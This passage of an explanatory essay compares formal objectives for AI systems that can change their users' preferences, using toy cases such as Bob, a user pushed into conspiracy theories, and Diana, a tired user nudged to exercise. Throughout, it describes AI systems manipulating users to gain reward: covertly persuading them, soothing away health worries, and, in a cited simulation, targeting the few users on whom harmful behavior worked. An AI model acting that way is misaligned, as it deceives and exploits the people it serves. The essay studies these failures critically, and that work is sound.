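A designer who wants to rule out influence altogether can make that a condition. Under the constrained real-time objective, the system maximizes the sum of moment-by-moment scores but may use only policies that satisfy

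$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where ξ<sup>θ</sup> is the sequence of the person's cognitive states. By definition, such a policy has no influence on the reward function. This rules out exposing Bob, pushing Derek into poetry, serving clickbait and scaring the water drinker. Alice's assistant may order her salads if they leave her as worried as she would have been anyway, and it may look for the best salad in town. It may not soothe her into liking burgers.

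The problem is that the rule permits little else. A mathematics tutor that makes a child enjoy algebra violates it, and so does a therapy chatbot that helps anyone. Carroll and colleagues, who propose the objective, report that in most of their examples inaction is the only optimal policy under it.

The rule also has a loophole, because it compares the probabilities of Alice's cognitive states but not their causes. Suppose that without the assistant, there is a one in ten chance that a friend will visit Alice tonight and she will stop worrying. The assistant could keep the friend away and soothe Alice itself one time in ten. The rule would allow this, because her cognitive states would be as probable as they are without the assistant. The assistant could even choose to soothe her when doing so earns the most points. Requiring the probabilities to match under every set of outside circumstances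 would close the loophole, but the rule would then permit even less.

Every conversation changes people a little, so in practice a designer would have to replace exact equality with a tolerance, and somebody would have to set it. The rule would then resemble the limits Kanwal and Tran propose on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences.

### Letting every possible self veto

ParetoUD permits influence, provided that nobody the person could become would rather the system had done nothing. Let EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) be the expected total for policy π when R<sub>θ</sub> scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

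$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where Θ contains every cognitive state the person could reach under some policy. Inaction always passes. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues describe the condition as a generalization of Pettigrew's test for nudges, in which the person must approve both before and after.

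They illustrate it with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing, in which case Taylor stays stuck. These invented numbers follow the order of preferences in their example:

| Who scores the outcome | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor while stuck | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 3 |
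| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The selves disagree about which career is best, but all think staying stuck is worst. Under ParetoUD, the system should therefore persuade Taylor, whereas the constrained objective would forbid it. The scores needn't be on a common scale, because each self compares only its own numbers, so multiplying the teacher's row by 100 wouldn't change the result.

ParetoUD doesn't determine which career to choose. A system built by a cooking school could steer every person like Taylor toward cooking and still fully satisfy it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that rules from social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their preferences, might share the gains among the selves more fairly.

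For Bob, by contrast, inaction is the only policy that passes. Each exposure to conspiracy theories lowers natural Bob's total by 110 compared with inaction, so even a policy that exposes him once with a probability of one in a thousand lowers that total by 0.11 and fails. The result is the same if Bob starts out influenced, so ParetoUD doesn't lock him into that state.

Influenced Bob can also veto an action, although he may never exist. Suppose the system could also recommend a good science podcast, which would leave Bob in his natural state. Natural Bob scores the podcast at 12, compared with 10 for inaction. Influenced Bob scores it at −101, compared with −100 for inaction. The podcast fails because influenced Bob scores it slightly below inaction, even though only the system could create him and it never will. If the system were unable to show conspiracy theories, it could not create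 influenced Bob, and the podcast would pass. Under ParetoUD, giving a system more ways to influence people can therefore leave it with fewer permitted ways to help them.

According to Carroll and colleagues' calculations, the objectives recommend the following policies in their other examples:

| Person | Natural shifts | Constrained | ParetoUD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derek, who would hate being a poet | Encourage him | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
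| The reader who may tire of clickbait | Serve clickbait | Serve news | Serve news |
| Diana, who is tired and doesn't want to work out | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
| The man who drinks too little water | Scare him | Leave him alone | Scare him |

The last row is surprising because ParetoUD is supposed to protect every self, yet it allows scaring the man. Scaring him passes because he then drinks two units instead of one, which each of his possible selves prefers, including the anxious ones. But his own score for his day falls from −1 to −5. ParetoUD misses this loss because it compares the two ways of life separately for each self, and the anxious man would be just as anxious in both. The harm comes from turning him from one self into another, which none of these comparisons measures.

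### Measuring what would have happened

All these objectives require knowing what a person would have been like without the system, which no one can observe. A company can get closest by withholding the system from a random group of people and comparing them with its users. This estimates how preferences are distributed across a group without the system, which the constrained objective requires, but not how any particular user would have turned out.

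Detecting small effects also requires large groups. An experiment needs nearly 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of people who change their minds, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The constraint requires the difference to be exactly zero, which no experiment can show.

Some objectives need more than a comparison of groups. The path-specific objective depends on how Alice would behave if she ate the burgers while her mind developed as though she had eaten salads. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, although a simulation can calculate them. ParetoUD requires the opinions of versions of a person that the designer may hope never to create. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning these opinions from other people already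 in the same cognitive states, which would work if people in the same state evaluate things alike. For Bob, the designer would ask existing conspiracy theorists what they think of being left alone.

A measured difference also doesn't show how the system produced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company randomly assigns people to three groups. The first has no chatbot. The second uses a chatbot that covertly argues against their views on a tax, and after two months their average opinion has moved 3 percentage points compared with the first group. The third has one conversation with a chatbot that argues openly, and their average opinion moves 15 points.

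The constrained objective would forbid both the covert campaign and the open conversation, since it allows no difference from inaction. If it tolerated a difference of up to 5 points, it would allow the campaign and forbid the conversation, although many people would object more to the campaign. The formula doesn't account for whether people know the system is trying to persuade them.

An experiment like this would measure opinion on one tax, a small part of a person's cognitive state. It would not show whether the chatbot changed what people wanted from it, how much they relied on it or how they would rate its answers, and those are the changes that would raise a system's reward. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on user ratings learned to pick out the 2% of users on whom harmful behavior worked. The chatbot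 argues about a topic the company selected, while a system trained for reward would search for whichever changes in its users raised its reward most.

To measure those changes, researchers could randomly assign people to use such a system or go without it, then ask both groups to score the same recorded conversations. Any average difference between the groups' scores would be an effect of the system on how its users judge it.

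## Whether an objective can be chosen without a value judgment

An experiment can measure how a system changes its users' evaluations, but the designer still has to decide whether the old evaluations or the new ones should count. Sometimes this makes no difference, because the person would want the same behavior from the system before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues use the term normative ambiguity for the remaining cases. A model is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have:

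$$\nexists\, \pi \ \text{ such that } \ EU_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} EU_\theta(\pi') \ \text{ for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

As before, EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) is the expected total score for policy π when R<sub>θ</sub> scores every step. Bob's case is ambiguous because natural Bob never wants exposure to conspiracy theories and influenced Bob always does. Taylor's case is also ambiguous because the cook and the teacher prefer different careers, although both think staying stuck is worst.

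The definition ignores how much the selves disagree. A model with two selves who differ by one point over the font size in an app is ambiguous, just like the model with natural and influenced Bob. Ambiguity also depends on what the system can do. If it couldn't expose Bob to conspiracy theories, he couldn't become influenced Bob, and the ambiguity would disappear.

Even an unambiguous case involves a small value judgment, that agreement among the selves a person could become is good enough. If those selves all share a prejudice, they will agree on a prejudiced policy.

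### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues argue that a model's mathematics may not be enough to resolve an ambiguous case correctly. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energized, she wants them every time, including future times when she will be tired and won't want them.

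| | Bob | Diana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State after the system does nothing | Natural | Tired |
| State after the system acts | Influenced | Energized |
| Scores in the first state | 10 for nothing, −100 for exposure | 10 for nothing, −100 for a nudge |
| Scores in the second state | −100 for nothing, 100 for exposure | −100 for nothing, 100 for a nudge |

Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, because they think energized Diana is her better self. Even if they are right about both, any rule that chooses a policy from the states, actions, probabilities and scores alone must treat Bob and Diana alike, since their models differ only in wording. Such a rule fails Diana if it never acts, fails Bob if it always acts, and fails each of them half the time if it tosses a coin. Carroll and colleagues therefore call the correct behavior unidentifiable from the structure of the model.

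The objectives in the earlier sections follow this pattern. Over three or more steps, a system with the moment-by-moment or final-preference objective influences both people. A system with the natural-shifts objective, the constrained objective or ParetoUD influences neither.

A designer can get both cases right by hand, using natural Bob's preferences for Bob and energized Diana's for Diana, but only by drawing on the stories that accompany the numbers. Carroll and colleagues think making such choices is easy for toy examples but often prohibitively hard for systems like a social media feed. Any selection of posts may push people toward or away from hobbies, travel plans and political parties, and a designer can't judge every case in advance.

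The argument's weak point is its premise about Diana. Someone who thinks a tired woman's "no" should be final would leave both people alone and see no conflict. Carroll and colleagues are unsure too, and rate leaving Diana alone as more or less desirable. A stronger example might be a patient who wants no medication reminders when he is depressed, but wants all of them when he is well, especially for the days when he will be depressed. If his two states have the same four numbers, the argument works for anyone who would send the reminders but leave Bob alone.

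### Adding the missing facts

A critic can reply that Bob and Diana look alike only because the model leaves out what distinguishes them. Perhaps the system tells Bob lies, while the trainer truthfully reminds Diana how she felt after her last workout. Perhaps Diana bought the trainer for this purpose. If the state included such facts, the two models would no longer match.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete model, but reply mainly that completing it would be difficult in practice. A designer would have to identify everything relevant and get people to express it as rewards, using learning methods that already fail to separate preferences from moods and mistakes. They add that even perfect methods might return the same numbers for Bob and Diana if scores from different people or different times have no common scale.

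The practical reply is sound, but it may stop applying as methods improve. A more lasting difficulty is that a new fact has no effect until a rule gives it weight. Suppose the model gains a variable that equals 1 if the system has deceived the person and 0 otherwise. A rule still has to treat 1 as worse than 0. Nearly everyone would accept that rule, but they would do so for moral reasons.

Even a designer who only wants to learn what someone prefers has to make a value judgment. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing a person isn't enough to work out both what they prefer and how rational they are. Someone who keeps losing at chess could be a bad player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose. The designer needs a normative assumption to choose between these explanations.

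It is also hard to find out how a change in preferences came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests that an AI system should follow some changes and ignore others, depending on whether people had considered all the information in front of them. But the reasons for a change were difficult to work out, even with repeated records of the same person's choices.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots may disempower their users, uses a written rubric to classify changes in users' positions. A change doesn't count as distortion if it is "genuine moral learning", meaning that the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. The rubric is sensible, and measuring distortion requires something like it, but whoever applies it must judge what is genuine and thoughtful. Influenced Bob might pass, because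 he may have thought about his conspiracy theories for months and feel that they express who he really is.

People can also judge a change by its result or by the process behind it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations made some people's moral judgments stricter and others' more lenient. The shifts persisted for 14 days, and users might not have been aware of the influence. Someone who approves of only the stricter shift is judging the result, while someone who objects to both is judging the process, and the experiment can't show which of them is right.

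### Preferences about preferences

Carroll and colleagues' model gives people no direct way to say which changes in their preferences they would welcome, although letting them decide may seem better. When Diana is tired, she can score a nudge, but she can't score the prospect of becoming someone who likes exercise.

Franklin and colleagues describe two kinds of preference that would fill this gap. Meta-preferences concern which preferences to have, as when people notice racist instincts in themselves and wish they didn't have them. Preference-change preferences concern how preferences form. For example, someone might be happy to acquire a taste through practice but object to acquiring it through subliminal messages.

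These additions can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Tired Diana may wish she were keener on exercise, but natural Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. If influenced Bob also wishes he could stop believing the conspiracy theories, both versions of Bob prefer the natural one.

The economist David George built a theory of welfare on second-order preferences in 2001. One objection is that these may change too, in which case third-order preferences would have to judge them, and so on without end. According to Carroll and colleagues, George replied that most changes affect only first-order preferences. Even when second-order preferences change, he argued, we can still assess the person's welfare as long as the two don't change together.

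Scoring a system by people's second-order preferences works well for a smoker who never stops wishing he could quit. It works less well for Bob, because people who adopt a conspiracy theory tend to be glad to have found what they see as the truth. His second-order preferences would change along with his first-order ones. Scoring the system this way would also give it a reason to change people's second-order preferences.

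The designer must also decide how much weight to give these preferences. Suppose tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 but adds 50 for becoming energized. Her total for the nudge is −50, compared with 10 for being left alone. The trainer does nothing if it goes by her total, but nudges her if second-order preferences always take priority. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they don't say how to weigh one against the other.

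A person's meta-preferences about preference change can therefore settle a case when they are strong and stable, provided the designer accepts their authority. If they change along with the person's other preferences, the designer has to choose between the earlier and later meta-preferences.

### Comparing selves by the size of their scores

When the selves disagree, a designer might add up their scores and choose the highest total. Each self can then exaggerate its scores, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting. Over ten steps, natural Bob can tip the total against exposure by lowering his score for the first exposure to −801. Influenced Bob can reverse that by raising his own score for exposure from 100 to 101, and so on. Adding scores therefore involves more than counting, because to end the contest someone must decide which scores are sincere and how many of natural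 Bob's points equal one of influenced Bob's.

One solution that seems fair is to rescale the scores so that each self gives 0 to its worst step and 1 to its best. Leaving Bob alone for H steps is then worth H, while constant exposure is worth H − 1, because natural Bob gives the first exposure 0. Leaving him alone now scores higher at every horizon, although with the original numbers it scored lower from three steps onward. The rescaling protects Bob, but it also means that the depressed patient never gets a reminder. It gives every self's strongest preference equal weight, even if one self is desperate and the other barely cares.

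Minimax regret, a cautious rule, also requires comparing the different selves. The system measures how far each plan falls short of each self's favorite plan, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. Over three steps, each exposure adds 110 points to natural Bob's shortfall, and each step without exposure adds 200 to influenced Bob's.

| Exposures in three steps | Natural Bob's shortfall | Influenced Bob's shortfall | Larger of the two |
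| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 110 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 220 | 200 | 220 |
| 3 | 330 | 0 | 330 |

The rule selects the plan that exposes Bob twice. Carroll and colleagues mention minimax regret only briefly, but expect it to have this sort of problem because it compares regret across selves.

### Inaction as the reference, and a veto for every self

Objectives that compare the system with its absence treat what would have happened anyway as an acceptable standard. Kanwal and Tran think this standard is reasonable for limiting manipulation but inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They argue that intervention may then be needed to preserve the person's agency. For an educational system, they suggest the right comparison might be a human tutor.

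The choice of reference can change whom a rule protects. Suppose Bob's feed has shown him conspiracy theories for years, and the company defines inaction as leaving the feed alone. ParetoUD now requires that every possible Bob do at least as well as he would under constant exposure. Influenced Bob loses 200 points for each step without exposure, so the rule blocks any change to the feed, even though natural Bob, whom it previously protected, hates it.

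The veto rests on two further value judgments, both of which a cautious designer could defend. One is that harming any possible self is worse than failing to help the others. The other is that every self should have equal power to block a policy, even a self that nobody would trust with an important decision, such as Bob after weeks of propaganda.

ParetoUD rejects inaction whenever another policy is better for some selves and worse for none, as in Taylor's case. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, but the reason they give, that inaction always passes its test, is not quite right. ParetoUD recommends inaction when the selves disagree too much for any other policy to be better for some and worse for none. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that designers in that position should consider whether to build the system at all, a decision that also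 requires a value judgment.

### Idealized preferences

A designer can also pick one reward function as the correct one. Under the privileged objective, the system maximizes

$$EU_{\theta^*}(\pi)$$

where θ* is a cognitive state that the designer has chosen. It could be natural Bob's or energized Diana's, or one that nobody has ever been in. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed evaluating things as an ideal observer would, and he thought such an observer would have to be omniscient. Coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, appeals to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished they were. A more modest version tries to remove cognitive biases from data about people's choices. If someone swears off doughnuts and then eats one, for example, such a method might not conclude that they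 truly prefer doughnuts.

Idealization can help by giving a good reason not to rely on influenced Bob's present ratings if he would abandon his theories once he knew the facts. But someone has to decide which conditions are ideal. Franklin and colleagues note that the usual conditions, such as rational reflection, full information and enough time, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones.

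Full information may not settle Diana's case either. She could know everything about the benefits of exercise and still be too tired to want it. Whoever defines the ideal Diana must decide whether she is rested, and that choice may determine whether the trainer nudges her.

Even a well-chosen θ* doesn't ensure that the person will keep the preferences it represents. If the designer privileges ambitious Derek's preferences, the assistant still encourages him to write poetry until he hates it.

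### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's proposal to weight past, present and future values treats a person as a collective of selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes taking a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. His present values might favor staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favor adopting. His book *Choosing for Changing Selves* combines the weighted values with the person's present beliefs about what will happen. Applied to an AI system's policy, this gives

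$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, EU_i(\pi), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where EU<sub>i</sub> is the expected total by self i's standards and w<sub>i</sub> is that self's weight.

If natural Bob has weight w and influenced Bob has weight 1 − w, each exposure changes the weighted total by −110w + 200(1 − w). This is negative when w is greater than 200/310, or about 65%, so the system then leaves Bob alone. Diana has the same threshold, so to nudge her and leave Bob alone, a designer would have to give tired Diana less weight than natural Bob. Pettigrew's approach allows this but requires the designer to state the judgment as a number.

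Carroll and colleagues doubt that weights and utilities separate cleanly. When natural Bob scores a future in which he is a happy conspiracy theorist, his score may already reflect how much he cares about that future self. Pettigrew distinguishes local utilities, which represent what someone values at one time, from global utilities, which also give weight to the person's values at other times. But a developer who asks Bob for a rating has no obvious way to tell which kind he has given.

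The weights given to a person's different selves also don't reflect how each self came about, unless whoever sets them takes this into account. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that preference change raises questions about autonomy that theorists have hardly considered.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, depending mainly on how they happen, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. On this view, an AI system shouldn't push Bob into his conspiracy theories or lock him into them.

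Ammann thinks the legitimacy of a preference change depends on how it happens. She imagines a man who comes to love jazz by going to concerts, because he suspects he is missing something, and a woman who comes to love it after a cult indoctrinates her. Loving jazz is harmless, so if something is wrong with the woman's change, it must be how it happened. Ammann tentatively judges legitimacy by how far the person directs the change and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it.

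A trainer that Diana bought and can mute does well on this test, while a feed that Bob doesn't understand and can't adjust does badly. This comparison has the advantage of not depending on whether exercise is good for people. But the two parts of the test, directing a change and being able to reverse it, can conflict. Alice directed her own change when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, but she was asking to lose the ability to reverse it. Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point, and wants to test it on parenting and education. Children acquire many of their values before they can direct the process.

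### Constraints on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran turn several such ideas into constraints for an AI system. The system tries to maximize the person's true well-being, which includes both satisfied preferences and objective aspects of human flourishing. Since it can't observe well-being directly, it works with an estimate. It may use only policies that respect what Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences, although here the designer sets them and the person need not hold them:

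- Inner coherence limits conflict among a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would regret what happened, judged by their preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may shift preferences compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids policies that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences.
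- Empowerment under uncertainty makes the system keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

An epistemic integrity constraint can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, exposing Bob to them increases the errors in his beliefs, so the constraint forbids it. A nudge to exercise needn't make Diana believe anything false. The constraint uses information that the original models lack, namely what people believe and whether the evidence supports it, so it doesn't refute the unidentifiability argument. It also covers only factual errors, so it would not stop a feed that led Bob to despise poor people without showing him anything untrue.

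Undesirable influence can satisfy some of the other constraints. Bob, once influenced, endorses his exposure in retrospect. After an assistant has soothed away Alice's worries about her health, she may have less inner conflict than before, because no health goal competes with her appetite. Bounded influence might prevent both changes, but only if the limits are tight enough. Kanwal and Tran don't specify those limits or the baseline. They say that such choices reflect normative commitments, and they describe their five constraints as "not uniquely correct".

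### Deferring to what people actually want

Russell's plan seems to spare designers these decisions. He proposes that a machine should aim to maximize the realization of human preferences, which it learns from people instead of from a list of values its engineers wrote. This helps prevent a few engineers from imposing their morality on everyone else. But Franklin and colleagues quote that objective and call any attempt to pursue it futile unless it accounts for AI's ability to change human preferences.

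*Position* (2026) argues that deferring to existing preferences is not neutral, because values help keep bad institutions in place. Values can outlast the events that produced them, which is one reason reforms imposed from above often fail. On this view, an AI system that fluently expresses whatever people already value, including favoritism toward their own group, strengthens the existing order. The paper argues instead for AI that holds to a floor of basic values, and predicts that such AI would weaken the social patterns "we have most reason to want destabilized". Deciding which patterns those are takes a moral judgment, and many people would rightly worry about who makes it.

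Russell's plan is still attractive as an application of the principle that people should run their own lives. That principle has wide support, but it is an ethical one. It also doesn't settle whether a designer should serve natural Bob or influenced Bob, since each wants to run his own life. The 2024 paper, which Russell coauthored with Carroll, concludes that designers face a tradeoff between cautious systems, which may favor inaction too much, and difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

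### Needing a choice doesn't make values objective

The unidentifiability argument doesn't depend on whether values are objective. Carroll and colleagues claim that even if one behavior really is correct, the model's structure may not reveal it. They separately doubt that a single correct objective exists, but the argument doesn't require that doubt. Someone who thinks morality is objective can accept the argument and conclude that designers need moral knowledge as well as a model, while someone who thinks values are only attitudes can accept it and conclude that the choice of objective will express somebody's attitudes.

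Having to choose an objective doesn't make every choice equally good. People with very different moral theories can agree that a company shouldn't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist to get better ratings. People also generally manage to help others whose wants change, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory of which self should count. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants may be able to do the same.

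A friend who helps Diana off the couch can know her well, make a judgment about her alone and apologize if it was wrong. A company that trains one assistant for millions of people applies its judgment to all of them, including those who would have chosen differently.
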